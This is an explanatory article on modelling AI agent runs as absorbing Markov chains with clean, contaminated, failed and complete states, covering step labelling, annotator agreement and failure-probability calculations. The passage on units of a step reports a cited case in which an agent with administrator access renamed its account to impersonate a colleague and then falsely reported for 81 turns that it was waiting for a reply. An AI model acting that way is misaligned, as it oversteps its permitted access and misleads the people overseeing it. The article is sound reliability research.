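# Absorbing Markov Chain Models of AI Agent Episodes with Error Recovery

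## How a Markov chain describes an agent episode

An absorbing Markov chain is a probability model of a process that moves step by step between a small number of states until it enters one that it never leaves. Software engineers have used such chains since around 1980 to estimate how often a program will fail. Researchers have recently begun to apply them to AI agents, which are systems, usually built around a language model, that carry out a task by taking actions (such as a search, a database query or a payment) and reading the results. Agents make mistakes and repair some of them, and the chain is useful because it can represent both.

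### One episode, step by step

An *episode* is one run of an agent from the start of a task until the agent finishes, fails or someone stops it. Its length is counted in *steps*, where a step is usually one output of the model together with its action and the observation that follows. In an invented example, a customer tells a shop's refund agent that a lamp from her May order arrived broken, and the resulting episode has seven steps.

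| Step | What the agent does | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the customer's message | Clean |
| 1 | Finds her account | Clean |
| 2 | Opens her March order instead of the May one | Contaminated |
| 3 | Works out a refund from the March prices | Contaminated |
| 4 | Compares the order date with her message, drops the figure and opens the May order | Clean |
| 5 | Reads the shop's refund policy | Clean |
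| 6 | Enters the lamp's price as $450, where the order has $45 | Contaminated |
| 7 | Sends the payment, which the shop cannot recall | Failed |

The chain keeps only the right-hand column. Each entry is a *state*, a label for the agent's situation at that point. *Clean* means there is no unrepaired error. *Contaminated* means there is one, whether or not the agent has noticed it. *Failed* means the damage is irreversible. A fourth state, *complete*, means the agent has finished the task, which did not happen in this episode. The move from contaminated back to clean at step 4 is a *recovery*. From here on, the term refers to a repair by the agent itself unless the text mentions outside help.

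A Markov chain consists of a set of states and the *transition probabilities* between them, which are the chances of moving from one state to another in a single step. Four of these probabilities define this example. An agent in the clean state makes an error with probability *q* and completes the task with probability *g*. An agent in the contaminated state recovers with probability *r* and fails permanently with probability *b*. The remaining probability in each state is the chance of staying there.

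| From ↓ to → | Clean | Contaminated | Failed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 1 − *q* − *g* | *q* | 0 | *g* |
| **Contaminated** | *r* | 1 − *r* − *b* | *b* | 0 |
| **Failed** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Complete** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the agent must be in one of the states after every step. The last two rows describe failed and complete, which are *absorbing states*, meaning that an agent that enters one stays there. Clean and contaminated are *transient*. An agent can move back and forth between them any number of times, but it eventually ends up in failed or complete.

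The zeros in the first two rows are modelling choices. The table has no direct transition from clean to failed, so it cannot represent an agent that wipes the wrong database without having made an earlier mistake. A modeller who worries about such cases has to give that transition a nonzero probability. The table also has no direct transition from contaminated to complete, so an agent that hands in work with an uncorrected error counts as having failed.

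The probability of any particular history is the product of the probabilities in the table for each of its steps. The refund episode contains two steps in which the agent stayed clean, two fresh errors, one step in which an error persisted, one recovery and one final failure. Given a clean start, its probability is (1 − *q* − *g*)² × *q*² × (1 − *r* − *b*) × *r* × *b*.

A Markov chain is absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and an absorbing state can be reached from every other state in one or more steps. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the example of a drunkard walking along a street with his home at one end and a bar at the other. At each of the three corners in between, he goes left or right with equal probability, and once he reaches home or the bar, he stays there. The agent's chain is absorbing whenever *g* and *b* are both above zero.

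### What multiplying success rates leaves out

A much simpler and widely used model of long tasks assumes that every step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that any error is fatal. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 percent per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 90 percent of the time and a hundred-step task about 37 percent. The formula is a useful warning that small error rates add up, but it cannot represent step 4 of the refund episode.

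The chain and the formula *pⁿ* give different answers after only two steps. If we ignore completion (*g* = 0), the task runs for a fixed number of steps. An agent that is clean after two steps either made no error, which has probability (1 − *q*)², or made an error at the first step and repaired it at the second, which has probability *q* × *r*. The probability of ending clean is the sum of the two, but *pⁿ*, with *p* = 1 − *q*, includes only the first. The number of histories that end clean doubles with each further step, to four after three steps and eight after four. Setting *r* to zero leaves only the error-free history, which has probability *pⁿ*.

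Recovery also makes an episode longer, which the formula *pⁿ* cannot represent because it fixes the length *n* in advance. The refund agent spent steps 3 and 4 on a detour, and a longer episode gives the agent more chances to go wrong. In the chain, the length depends on how often the agent errs and how quickly it gets back on course.

The per-step rate *p* can instead be calculated backwards from the share of whole tasks that succeed, so that it includes the effect of recoveries. The formula then gives the right answer for tasks of the same length, but it may be wrong for other lengths. This *p* combines an error rate with a repair rate, and their combined effect per step may differ between a 20-step task and a 200-step task.

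### Two assumptions

The products above are valid only under two assumptions, which cause most of the difficulty in using these models for real agents.

*Memorylessness* means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A cook making pancakes does not have this property if she burns the first one and turns down the heat for the second. The pan is on the stove and the batter is ready both times, but the second pancake has a different chance of burning because of what happened to the first.

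*Stationarity* means that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. A driver on an overnight journey does not meet this condition, because they are more likely to drift out of lane in the ninth hour than in the first.

A process can be memoryless even if its transition probabilities change over time. Kemeny and Snell (1976) give an example in an exercise in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, first published in 1960. The first toss uses a fair coin. If the last toss came up heads, the next toss also uses a fair coin, but if it came up tails, the *n*-th toss uses a coin whose chance of heads is 1/*n*. Only the last result matters, so the process is memoryless, yet the chance of going from tails to heads shrinks as the tossing continues. Kemeny and Snell call this a Markov process but not a Markov chain, since they reserve the second term for processes with unchanging transition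 probabilities.

They also note that memorylessness requires knowing the present state exactly. If we know only that the process is in one of two states, its earlier history may still help to predict where it goes next. The label "contaminated" covers both a wrong order that the agent has just opened and a wrong figure that has already spread into three later calculations, and the second may well be harder to undo. If so, how long the agent has been contaminated helps to indicate which of the two it faces, and the label alone is not enough to predict what happens next.

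The usual remedy is to include more information in the state. Another exercise in the same book has a process that, on reaching a certain state, must wait there for two more steps before it moves on. With the original five states this is not a Markov chain, because the next move depends on how long the process has been waiting. Adding states for the stages of the wait makes it one. Likewise, the cook becomes memoryless once the state includes the stove's setting. But each added state brings more probabilities to estimate.

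The word "stationary" also appears in the term *stationary distribution*, which means a spread of probability over the states that one further step leaves unchanged. A chain is stationary in the sense used here if the entries of its table stay fixed, even if the probability of being in each state changes. The refund agent is certain to start out clean, and the probability of finding it in each state then shifts from step to step while *q*, *r*, *b* and *g* stay fixed. Any division of the probability between failed and complete is a stationary distribution of this absorbing chain, so we can't use stationary distributions to work out how often the agent fails.

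The *hazard*, the chance that an episode still running will fail at its next step, rises at the start of an episode even though the transition probabilities stay constant. It is zero at the first step, because a clean agent cannot fail directly. At the second step it is *b* times the chance that an agent still at work is contaminated by then, or *bq*/(1 − *g*). More frequent failures over the first few steps are therefore not, by themselves, evidence against stationarity.

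### From program modules to agents

Kemeny and Snell trace the basic ideas of Markov chains to A. A. Markov in 1907, and their own contribution was to make the finite case easy to compute. They showed that two kinds of chain, absorbing and *ergodic*, suffice for all types of problem. Ergodic chains keep moving among their states indefinitely. For absorbing chains, they based the answers on a "fundamental matrix", a table of the expected number of visits to each transient state before the process ends. Most other quantities of interest can be computed from it with elementary matrix operations, which they had already programmed for an IBM 704.

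One of their theorems matters for everything that follows. It shows that an absorbing chain ends with probability 1, but not which ending it reaches. In the agent's chain, every step from a transient state has at least a probability *c* of ending the episode, where *c* is the smaller of *g* and *b*. The chance that the episode is still going after *k* steps is therefore at most (1 − *c*)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. In general, an ending may be several steps away, and the same argument works with blocks of steps.

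Researchers began applying Markov chains to software reliability around 1980. Littlewood (1979), in *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure*, described a program as modules that pass control to one another, where both the modules and the handovers can fail. Later writers most often build on Cheung (1980). *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* starts from the observation that a program with known errors can still give reliable service if the user's requests never reach the defective parts. Reliability therefore depends on both the quality of each module and how often a given group of users causes it to run.

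In *How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?*, Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur (2000) model a program as a Markov chain whose states are the program's modules and two absorbing states, one for correct output and one for failure. Each module has a reliability, the probability that it does its work correctly. Suppose module A has reliability 0.99 and, when it works correctly, passes control to module B 60 percent of the time and to module C otherwise. The chain then moves from A to B with probability 0.594, to C with probability 0.396 and to failure with probability 0.01. The program's reliability is the total probability of all paths from its entry to correct output. There may be infinitely many such paths, since modules can call each other in loops, and the fundamental matrix gives the sum of their probabilities.

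Those multiplications depend on the strong assumption that modules fail independently of one another. Module B's reliability is the same number whichever modules ran before it and whatever they passed on. Popic, Desovski and colleagues (2005) criticized this whole family of models in *Error propagation in the reliability analysis of component based systems*, objecting that the models almost always overlook the errors that one component passes to the next. In a related thesis, Popic examined an automated system for controlling staff access and found that error propagation significantly changed its predicted reliability.

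A second simplifying assumption is that any module's failure brings down the program. *Reliability of Module Based Software System* (Banerjee and Sarkar, 2007) relaxes this assumption by distinguishing benign from catastrophic failures. Its model is intended for control software that detects its own internal errors.

The four-state chain partly addresses these complaints. Its states describe the condition of the work, while Cheung's describe which piece of code is running. The "contaminated" state covers a case his model had no label for, in which the run continues with an error inside it. But the chain still assumes a good deal of independence. The recovery probability *r* is the same for an error made a moment ago and for the fifth error of the episode, and data are needed to determine whether agents behave that way. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits absorbing chains to recorded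 runs of language-model agents, draws on both Kemeny and Snell and Cheung, and treats memorylessness as an assumption to test.

### What people want to know from the model

The same paper describes a hypothetical financial company whose refund agent succeeds on 72 percent of benchmark tasks at the first attempt. The company wants to know what would happen if it allowed the agent more steps or gave it a backup search tool, but it can't work this out from the 72 percent figure. Questions like these can be reduced to three.

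In the running example, the probability of final failure is the probability that an episode that starts clean ends in the failed state rather than the complete state. Siegrist (1988), in *Reliability of systems with Markov transfer of control*, studied modular systems with the same two endings.

Two agents with the same overall failure rate can differ greatly in how soon they fail. This timing is what matters for an agent that runs for weeks with no natural finish, because such an agent eventually fails, however good it is at repairing errors. That follows from the theorem about absorption when the model has no complete state and *q* and *b* are above zero. One measure of timing is the mean number of transitions until failure, which Siegrist (1988) used in *Reliability of systems with Markov transfer of control, II*. Another is the *survival probability*, the chance that the agent has not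 failed by a given step.

To measure how much recovery helps, we compare the agent with the same agent at a different *r*. The contaminated row has to add up to 1, so any increase in *r* must lower another probability in the row. If *b* falls, the agent now repairs errors that would have been fatal at that very step. If the chance of staying contaminated falls, the agent repairs sooner what it might have repaired later anyway. The second improvement helps less than the first, and we can't tell which one took place if we know only that an agent's recovery rate rose by ten points.

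## Choosing the states and labelling the steps

The probabilities in a chain come from counting moves between states in *rollouts*, the recorded steps of test episodes. The moves in the refund episode are easy to count because its table lists every mistake. A real rollout is a log of messages, tool calls and results with no mistakes marked, so two careful people can build different chains from the same log.

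### The unit of a step

A step is usually one turn of the model. In *Failure as a Process*, a study of agents that write code in a terminal, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) count one piece of reasoning and one action together as a step. A team could instead count only tool calls, or only changes to the outside world such as payments and sent messages. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Annotrace* that ordinary text-annotation tools don't represent steps or tool calls, which leaves annotators unsure what to count.

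The refund episode gives different rates under each choice. Each estimate below is the number of times the agent made a move, divided by the number of steps it took from the state where that move starts.

| Unit | Steps in the episode | *q* | *r* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model turn | 7 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Tool call | 6 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| External change | 1 | 0/1 | no data | no data |

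In step 3, the agent calculates a refund without using a tool. Leaving this step out raises the recovery rate from a third to a half, although the agent's behaviour is the same. If only external changes count as steps, the payment is the only step in the episode. The agent then goes straight from clean to failed, which the four-state table does not allow, and the recovery at step 4 is no longer counted.

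In a real run, the error rate can depend even more on what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The log has 201 events, 98 of which are actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. The agent erred in 100 percent of its external changes, 2 percent of its actions and 1 percent of the logged events.

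Units can't be converted into one another by a fixed factor, because an agent in trouble takes more turns to do the same work. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The unit should therefore match the claim. A bank that wants to know how many payments in a thousand go wrong should count payments, while a team studying how agents repair their mistakes should count model turns, which are a finer unit. Logging all the counters adds little overhead and lets others recompute the rates later.

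### What counts as an error

"Contaminated" describes the condition of the work, so an event that leaves the work sound does not count as an error in the chain. If a search times out and the refund agent tries again, the agent stays in the clean state throughout.

In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 rollouts as correct, incorrect or neutral. For example, a request to a valid web address that happens to return an error is neutral. In the chain, a neutral step leaves the state unchanged.

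Their labelling rule also comes close to defining the contaminated state. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an independent subtask. Suppose the refund agent types in the wrong price, $450, and then correctly answers a separate question about opening hours. That answer counts as correct, but the wrong price is still in the form. A team that converted these labels directly into states would record a recovery even though the agent hadn't corrected the price.

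A workable rule is to count a mistake only if it would spoil the result or cause harm if left uncorrected. The four-state chain treats any episode that ends with an uncorrected error as a failure, so without this rule a harmless misplaced bracket would make the episode a failure. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports 841 errors in 148 rollouts, with at least one error in 575 of the 1,987 logged operations (29 percent). But 353 of the errors were formatting mistakes or departures from instructions, and annotators rated about 44 percent of the wider category that includes them as low-impact.

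Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a similar test for a narrower purpose. They call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn a failed run into a successful one. If a run has several such errors, they take the earliest. Their corpus, Who&When, marks this step in 184 failed runs. These marks are useful for debugging but are a poor source for *q*, because each run gets exactly one. *CatchBench* (2026) cautions that a run may contain other poor steps, and errors that the agent repaired are not marked.

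### When an error is over, and when it is final

Recovery is harder to establish than error, because an agent can notice a problem, change course and still keep the mistake. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured these separately. He ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and planted a single fault in the tools. Some faults produced an error message, while others returned a plausible but wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an error message and 58.8 percent of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 percent of comparable cases where the tool worked properly, so expressed doubt is weak evidence of a fault.

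Noticing a fault also does not mean that the agent repaired it. Agents that noticed the fault reached the expected final state 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for agents that did not. This comparison combines different kinds of fault. Within each kind, agents that noticed the fault were more likely to recover, but the link weakened once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models.

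Comparing final states also does not reliably show whether an agent repaired an error. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time, so a mismatch does not prove that an error survived. After a silently corrupted value, 60.4 percent of runs still matched, partly because an agent that only reads the wrong value may report it to the user without changing anything in the environment.

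How an agent handles its mistake is better evidence of recovery than an apology. At step 4 the refund agent drops the wrong figure and opens the right order. If it had opened the right order but kept the old figure, it would still be contaminated, even if it had apologised sincerely. An annotator should be able to identify the step where the agent stopped using the wrong item and check that the agent does not use it again.

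Final failure needs an equally firm test. An agent can correct a wrong belief while it is still working, but it cannot take back an irrevocable payment or make a stranger forget a disclosed password. Restoring the agent from a saved copy doesn't undo these errors, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a restored agent may send the same payment again. If a human can reverse the payment, the modeller has to decide whether the claim is about the agent alone or the agent with its supervisors.

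The chain treats an agent as contaminated until it causes irreversible damage or hands in the wrong work, even if the run looks lost earlier. Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each of 1,184 failed coding runs. Half the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half had passed their last chance of recovery by about step 12, and half had shown an outward sign of trouble by about step 16. But the researchers stress that "unrecoverable" means only that they did not see the agent recover. Another run in the same position, or the same run with more time, might have done so.

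An episode can also end because it reaches a step limit. In Kraishan's experiment, 27 percent of trials stopped at a cap of 15 tool calls. Such an episode is *censored*, meaning that it ended before the agent reached an absorbing state, so we don't know which one it would have reached. Labelling it "failed" makes the agent's failure rate depend on where the cap was set.

### Splitting and merging states

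*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that about 75 percent of failures were silent, meaning that the output looked plausible and nothing signalled an error. If agents repair visible errors sooner than unnoticed ones, a model with only one contaminated state will hide the difference.

Kemeny and Snell first published the exact condition under which merging states is harmless, called *lumpability*. The grouped process is a Markov chain from every possible start if and only if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each other group. In symbols, for any two groups *A* and *B*, the sum of *p(i, j)* over all states *j* in *B* must be the same for every state *i* in *A*.

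Suppose that half of an agent's errors are visible and half go unnoticed, with these invented probabilities at each later step:

| Kind of error | Recovers | Fails for good | Stays contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Unnoticed | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The two rows have the same probability of failure but different probabilities of recovery, so the condition does not hold. Right after an error, the chance of recovering at the next step is 35 percent, the average of 60 and 10 percent. Among agents that are still contaminated one step later, 71 percent have an unnoticed error, because most of the noticed errors are gone. Their chance of recovery is 25 percent. After another step it is 17 percent, and it keeps falling towards 10 percent. The merged process is not memoryless, because the mix of errors labelled "contaminated" changes over time even though each kind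 of error behaves as before.

For this mixture, a merged chain still correctly predicts the share of errors that end in final failure before the agent gets back to clean. Counting all contaminated steps together gives a recovery rate of about 0.19 per step, and with *b* at 0.05 the predicted share is 20.5 percent. But the chain gets the timing wrong, and its predicted share is also wrong when the mixture changes. If a new set of tasks makes 80 percent of errors unnoticed, the true share rises to 28 percent, while the merged chain still predicts 20.5 percent.

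The difference may be smaller in real agents. Kraishan found that agents noticed timeouts and corrupted values at very different rates, but reached the expected final state about equally often after either. The case for separate states depends on measured recovery rates, and a team can measure these only if its annotators labelled the two kinds of error separately.

The same condition determines whether a repaired error should return the agent to the clean state or move it to a separate "recovered" state. The two states can be merged if an agent that has repaired an error is just as likely to err again, and just as likely to finish, as one that never made an error. A recovered agent could be more likely to err because the rejected figure remains in the conversation and may resurface, or less likely because it may check its work more carefully. Annotators should label "recovered" separately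 at first, because merging two labels later takes one line of code, while splitting one requires rereading every rollout.

### What 95 failed runs show about labels

Wang and colleagues studied where errors start and what happens to them in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When and seven from a second public corpus. For each run, a fresh instance of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, read the whole log and filled in 38 fields, including the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

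In the Who&When runs, this fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure typically came another 67% of the run later. The model's starting point matched the decisive step marked by human experts in 40 of the 88 runs. It was earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it was earlier, a wrong assumption had usually entered the plan or the list of facts first, and an agent then acted on it at the step the experts marked.

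The two dates measure different things, so the gap does not prove the human labels wrong, but it does make it risky to use the decisive step as the start of contamination. Suppose a 20-step run ends in failure. If the error enters at step 4, the agent takes four steps from the clean state, one of them an error, and sixteen from the contaminated state, the last of them fatal. That gives *q* = 1/4 and *b* = 1/16. Dating the same error at step 12 gives *q* = 1/12 and *b* = 1/8, which understates how often the agent errs and overstates how quickly its errors become fatal.

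The study also shows how easily an annotator can record a recovery that did not happen. A deviation was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs (31 percent), and 34 runs included a response, usually a retry or a new plan. No response removed the fault completely, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form. An annotator who treats every new plan as a repair would record a recovery and then a new error each time, overstating both *r* and *q*.

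These agents did sometimes recover from errors. In most of the 11 runs where the model's date was later than the human one, the agents had fixed the marked error and then failed because of another. The annotator was looking for a fault that led to the final failure, so a fully repaired fault could not qualify.

Failed runs alone are not enough to estimate a recovery rate. Suppose 100 agents each make one error, 80 repair it and finish, and 20 fail. The failed runs contain 20 errors and no recoveries, so the estimated recovery rate would be zero instead of 80 percent. Successful runs also contain errors. Fan and colleagues labelled both kinds of run and found that between 3.8 and 14 percent of the steps in successful rollouts were incorrect, depending on the benchmark. Using only successful runs would bias the estimate upward, so the sample needs both kinds in the proportions in which they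 occurred.

Some failures are not caused by the agent. Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the longer Who&When runs ended the same way: the model provider's content filter rejected a request, the coordinating agent crashed, and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search of the raw logs, which did not rely on Claude's judgement, found the crash in 26 of the corpus's 58 runs from a hand-built system. The software supplied the answer in 25 of them, and human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs.

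The chain needs a separate absorbing state for such endings. An operator who wants the failure rate of the whole product should include them. An analyst making a claim about the agent may be able to treat them as censored, provided that the crashes are unrelated to how the agent was doing. That condition may not hold if contaminated runs last longer and so have more chances to trigger the filter. Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 runs, of a possible 5,040, that had stopped abnormally or never completed. This suits a study of agent behaviour but would make a failure rate incomplete.

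### How far to trust the labels

Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement varies a great deal with the question. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) had a human and a model classify what an agent was doing at each of 56 steps, and their agreement was at the low end of the range.

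| Study | Labels | Annotators | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Correct, neutral or incorrect step | Two humans | 0.77 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Key labels of failed runs | Two humans | 0.78–0.94 |
| Kraishan | Whether the agent saw a problem | Human and model | 0.69 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | Four kinds of activity | Human and model | 0.11–0.43 |
| Huang and colleagues | Labels on multi-agent runs | Two models | 0.82 |

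The human annotators with high agreement had some help. Both annotators in the study by Zhao and colleagues started from the same draft by a language model, which may have pulled them towards the same answer. Fan and colleagues also showed their annotators model answers, but checked the effect by having a separate group relabel 100 rollouts without them. The new labels matched the original ones on 84 percent of steps, compared with 89 percent agreement between the original annotators. Agreement between two models is weak evidence of accuracy, because both can make the same mistakes.

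Coarse labels are safer than fine ones because annotators agree on them more. Kraishan's κ was only 0.47 until he stopped separating agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that explained it away. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) similarly reports high agreement on broad types of action and lower agreement at finer levels. This conflicts with the advice to split states, and a distinction that annotators cannot draw reliably should not become a state.

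Annotators can also agree on most steps but disagree about transitions. If one annotator places an error at step 10 of a 20-step run and another places it at step 12, they agree on 18 of the 20 steps but disagree about when the only error happened. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested matched the human label on 81.6 percent of steps, but found the right first error, or correctly reported none, in only 65.8 percent of rollouts. The models were also biased towards labelling steps correct, which would make *q* too low.

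False alarms do more damage when errors are rare. Suppose an agent errs on 2 percent of the steps it takes from a clean state, and an annotator catches 90 percent of those errors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound steps. The labels then show an error rate of 6.7 percent, and nearly three quarters of the flagged errors never happened. The next step will usually look fine, so most of these false errors also add a false recovery to the data.

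Planting errors helps with the dating problem because the experimenter knows where each one went in, but planted errors can be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026) found this in *Auditing Failure Attribution* when they examined Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inject an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. In one part of the benchmark, a simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found the planted error in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which read the whole run, found it in only 56 to 59 percent.

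Models that Xu and Gao trained on those labels scored almost perfectly, but partly by detecting where the agent's written reasoning stopped, which was right after the planted error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. On another benchmark, the word-based classifier found 66 percent of planted errors but only 20 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones. A team should therefore check its annotator, human or model, on errors that agents made themselves.

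### A labelling protocol

The following procedure assumes a team that wants to fit the four-state chain to its own agent.

1. Write down the claim the chain has to support, and choose the step unit to match it. Log model turns, tool calls, external changes and elapsed time for every episode anyway.

2. Draw a random sample from all the episodes that started, including successes, censored episodes and crashes. If failures are rare and the team samples more of them, it must record the sampling rates so that it can weight the counts later.

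3. Write a short codebook with an example and a near miss for each state, then try it on about 20 rollouts. When Wang and colleagues did so, they found 14 places where their categories did not fit the logs. Fix the codebook before the main round, and relabel the trial rollouts with the final version.

4. Read each rollout twice. On the first reading, hide the outcome and note what was visible at each step. On the second, trace every error back to the step where the wrong item first entered the work, which is often clear only in hindsight.

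5. For each error, record when it entered, when the agent first noticed it, and when the wrong item went out of use, with a pointer to the evidence in the log. Leave the repair date blank if there is no such evidence. Keep visible, unnoticed and recovered as separate labels for now.

6. Record how the episode ended separately from the agent's last state: completed, failed irreversibly, handed in wrong work, reached a limit, or stopped by the surrounding software.

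7. Have two people label a subset independently, without a model's draft, and compare their dates for errors and repairs as well as their step labels. If a model labels the rest, test it against the agreed human labels and report its missed errors and false alarms separately, since correcting the estimates requires both.

8. Merge two states only after comparing their probabilities of moving to every other group, and keep the unmerged labels with the data.

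Labelling the steps is slow. Deshpande and colleagues took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate each rollout, or nearly two hours including four rounds of checking. With the same checking, 100 rollouts would take close to 200 hours.

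## Calculating failure risk from the transition probabilities

A team can estimate the transition probabilities by labelling its rollouts and counting the moves between states. It might find, for example, that an agent errs on 3 percent of its steps from the clean state. A shop that wants to know how many refunds will go wrong has to combine these probabilities using some matrix arithmetic, which is short enough to do by hand for the four-state chain.

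The example uses the invented values *q* = 0.03, *r* = 0.20, *b* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.05. The calculation treats its inputs as exact, so any sampling error in real estimates would carry over to the results.

### Expected visits to each state

With these values, the two transient rows of the transition table are:

| From ↓ to → | Clean | Contaminated | Failed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 |
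| **Contaminated** | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 |

The four numbers on the left, for moves between clean and contaminated, form a matrix that textbooks call *Q*, which is unrelated to the error rate *q*. The matrix power *Qᵏ* gives the probabilities for *k* steps. For example, an agent that starts clean is clean after two steps with probability 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.8524. The first term is the probability of staying clean throughout, and the second is the probability of making an error and repairing it on the next step. The entries of *Qᵏ* shrink towards zero as *k* grows, because more episodes have ended.

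The average number of steps that the agent takes from the clean state is the sum of the probabilities that it is clean at the start, after one step, after two steps and so on. Doing this for every pair of states gives the infinite sum *I* + *Q* + *Q*² + *Q*³ + …. The identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, represents the agent's position before the first step. LibreTexts proves that this sum equals the inverse of *I* − *Q*, just as 1 + *x* + *x*² + … equals 1/(1 − *x*) for a number *x* between 0 and 1. This inverse is called the fundamental matrix, *N*.

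In the example, *I* − *Q* has the rows (0.08, −0.03) and (−0.20, 0.25). Inverting a two-by-two matrix means swapping the two diagonal entries, changing the sign of the other two, and dividing every entry by the determinant, which here is 0.08 × 0.25 − 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.014.

| Starting state | Steps taken from clean | Steps taken from contaminated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 17.86 | 2.14 | 20 |
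| **Contaminated** | 14.29 | 5.71 | 20 |

The first entry can be checked by hand. The agent starts in the clean state once, and after that it can only be there because it stayed or recovered. So the entry should equal 1 + 0.92 × 17.86 + 0.20 × 2.14, and it does. For a chain with many states, a computer inverts the matrix and a simulation can check the result. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compared the matrix formula with 100,000 simulated runs for each of 2,500 random chains with 5 to 500 transient states. Every error was below the paper's 5 percent threshold. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether real agents behave like the chain.

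The average episode lasts 20 steps from either starting state because *g* and *b* are both 0.05, which gives each step a 5 percent chance of ending the episode whichever state the agent is in. If *g* and *b* differed, the average length would depend on the starting state and on *r*.

### How a task episode ends

An agent that starts clean takes an average of 2.14 steps from the contaminated state, each with a 5 percent chance of failure. An episode can fail only once, so the average number of failures per episode equals the probability of failure, which is 2.14 × 0.05, or 10.7 percent. The probability of completion is 17.86 × 0.05, or 89.3 percent. An agent that starts contaminated, perhaps because it took over unfinished work that contained an error, fails 28.6 percent of the time.

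A shorter argument gives the same result. Once the agent has made an error, each step repairs it (*r* = 0.20), makes it fatal (*b* = 0.05) or leaves it in place. Steps that leave the error in place don't affect whether repair or failure comes first, so the probability that the error becomes fatal is *b*/(*r* + *b*) = 0.2. On each clean step, the agent therefore makes an error that will prove fatal with probability 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 (where *q* = 0.03) and completes the task with probability *g* = 0.05. The probability of failure is the first of these divided by their sum, which is *qb*/(*qb* + *g*(*r* + *b*)), or 10.7 percent.

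If the agent could not recover, and the 20 percent of contaminated steps that led to recovery instead left it contaminated, every error would eventually lead to failure. The agent would leave the clean state only by completing the task or making an error, so it would complete the task with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.03) = 62.5 percent. Recovery therefore raises the probability of completion by 27 percentage points in this example.

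These are probabilities for episodes that run until they end. Real tests have step limits, and the hypothetical company with the refund agent wanted to know what raising the limit would do. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* answers this with the expression (*I* − *Qᵈ*)*N*, which gives the average visits within the first *d* steps by subtracting those that would come later. Multiplying the visits by the chances of completing or failing gives this table for the example:

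| Step limit | Completed | Failed | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.1% | 6.0% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 82.6% | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 88.8% | 10.6% | 0.6% |
| None | 89.3% | 10.7% | 0% |

Raising the limit from 20 to 50 steps increases the completion rate by 24 percentage points and the failure rate by almost 4. A 20-step test that counted stopped episodes as failures would give a failure rate of 42 percent for an agent whose actual rate is under 11 percent. Wang and colleagues recommend using separate columns like these for real data and treating completion as an outcome that competes with failure.

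Some benchmarks report passᵏ, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If the attempts are independent, passᵏ is the completion probability raised to the power *k*, so the example agent succeeds in all five of five attempts 57 percent of the time. But attempts at the same task usually share its difficulty. If the agent always completed half of the tasks and completed the other half 78.6 percent of the time, its average would still be 89.3 percent, but passᵏ for five attempts would be 65 percent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that shared conditions always raise passᵏ above the value calculated by assuming independence, and suggests using the difference as a warning that the attempts are not independent.

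### Two ways to raise the recovery rate

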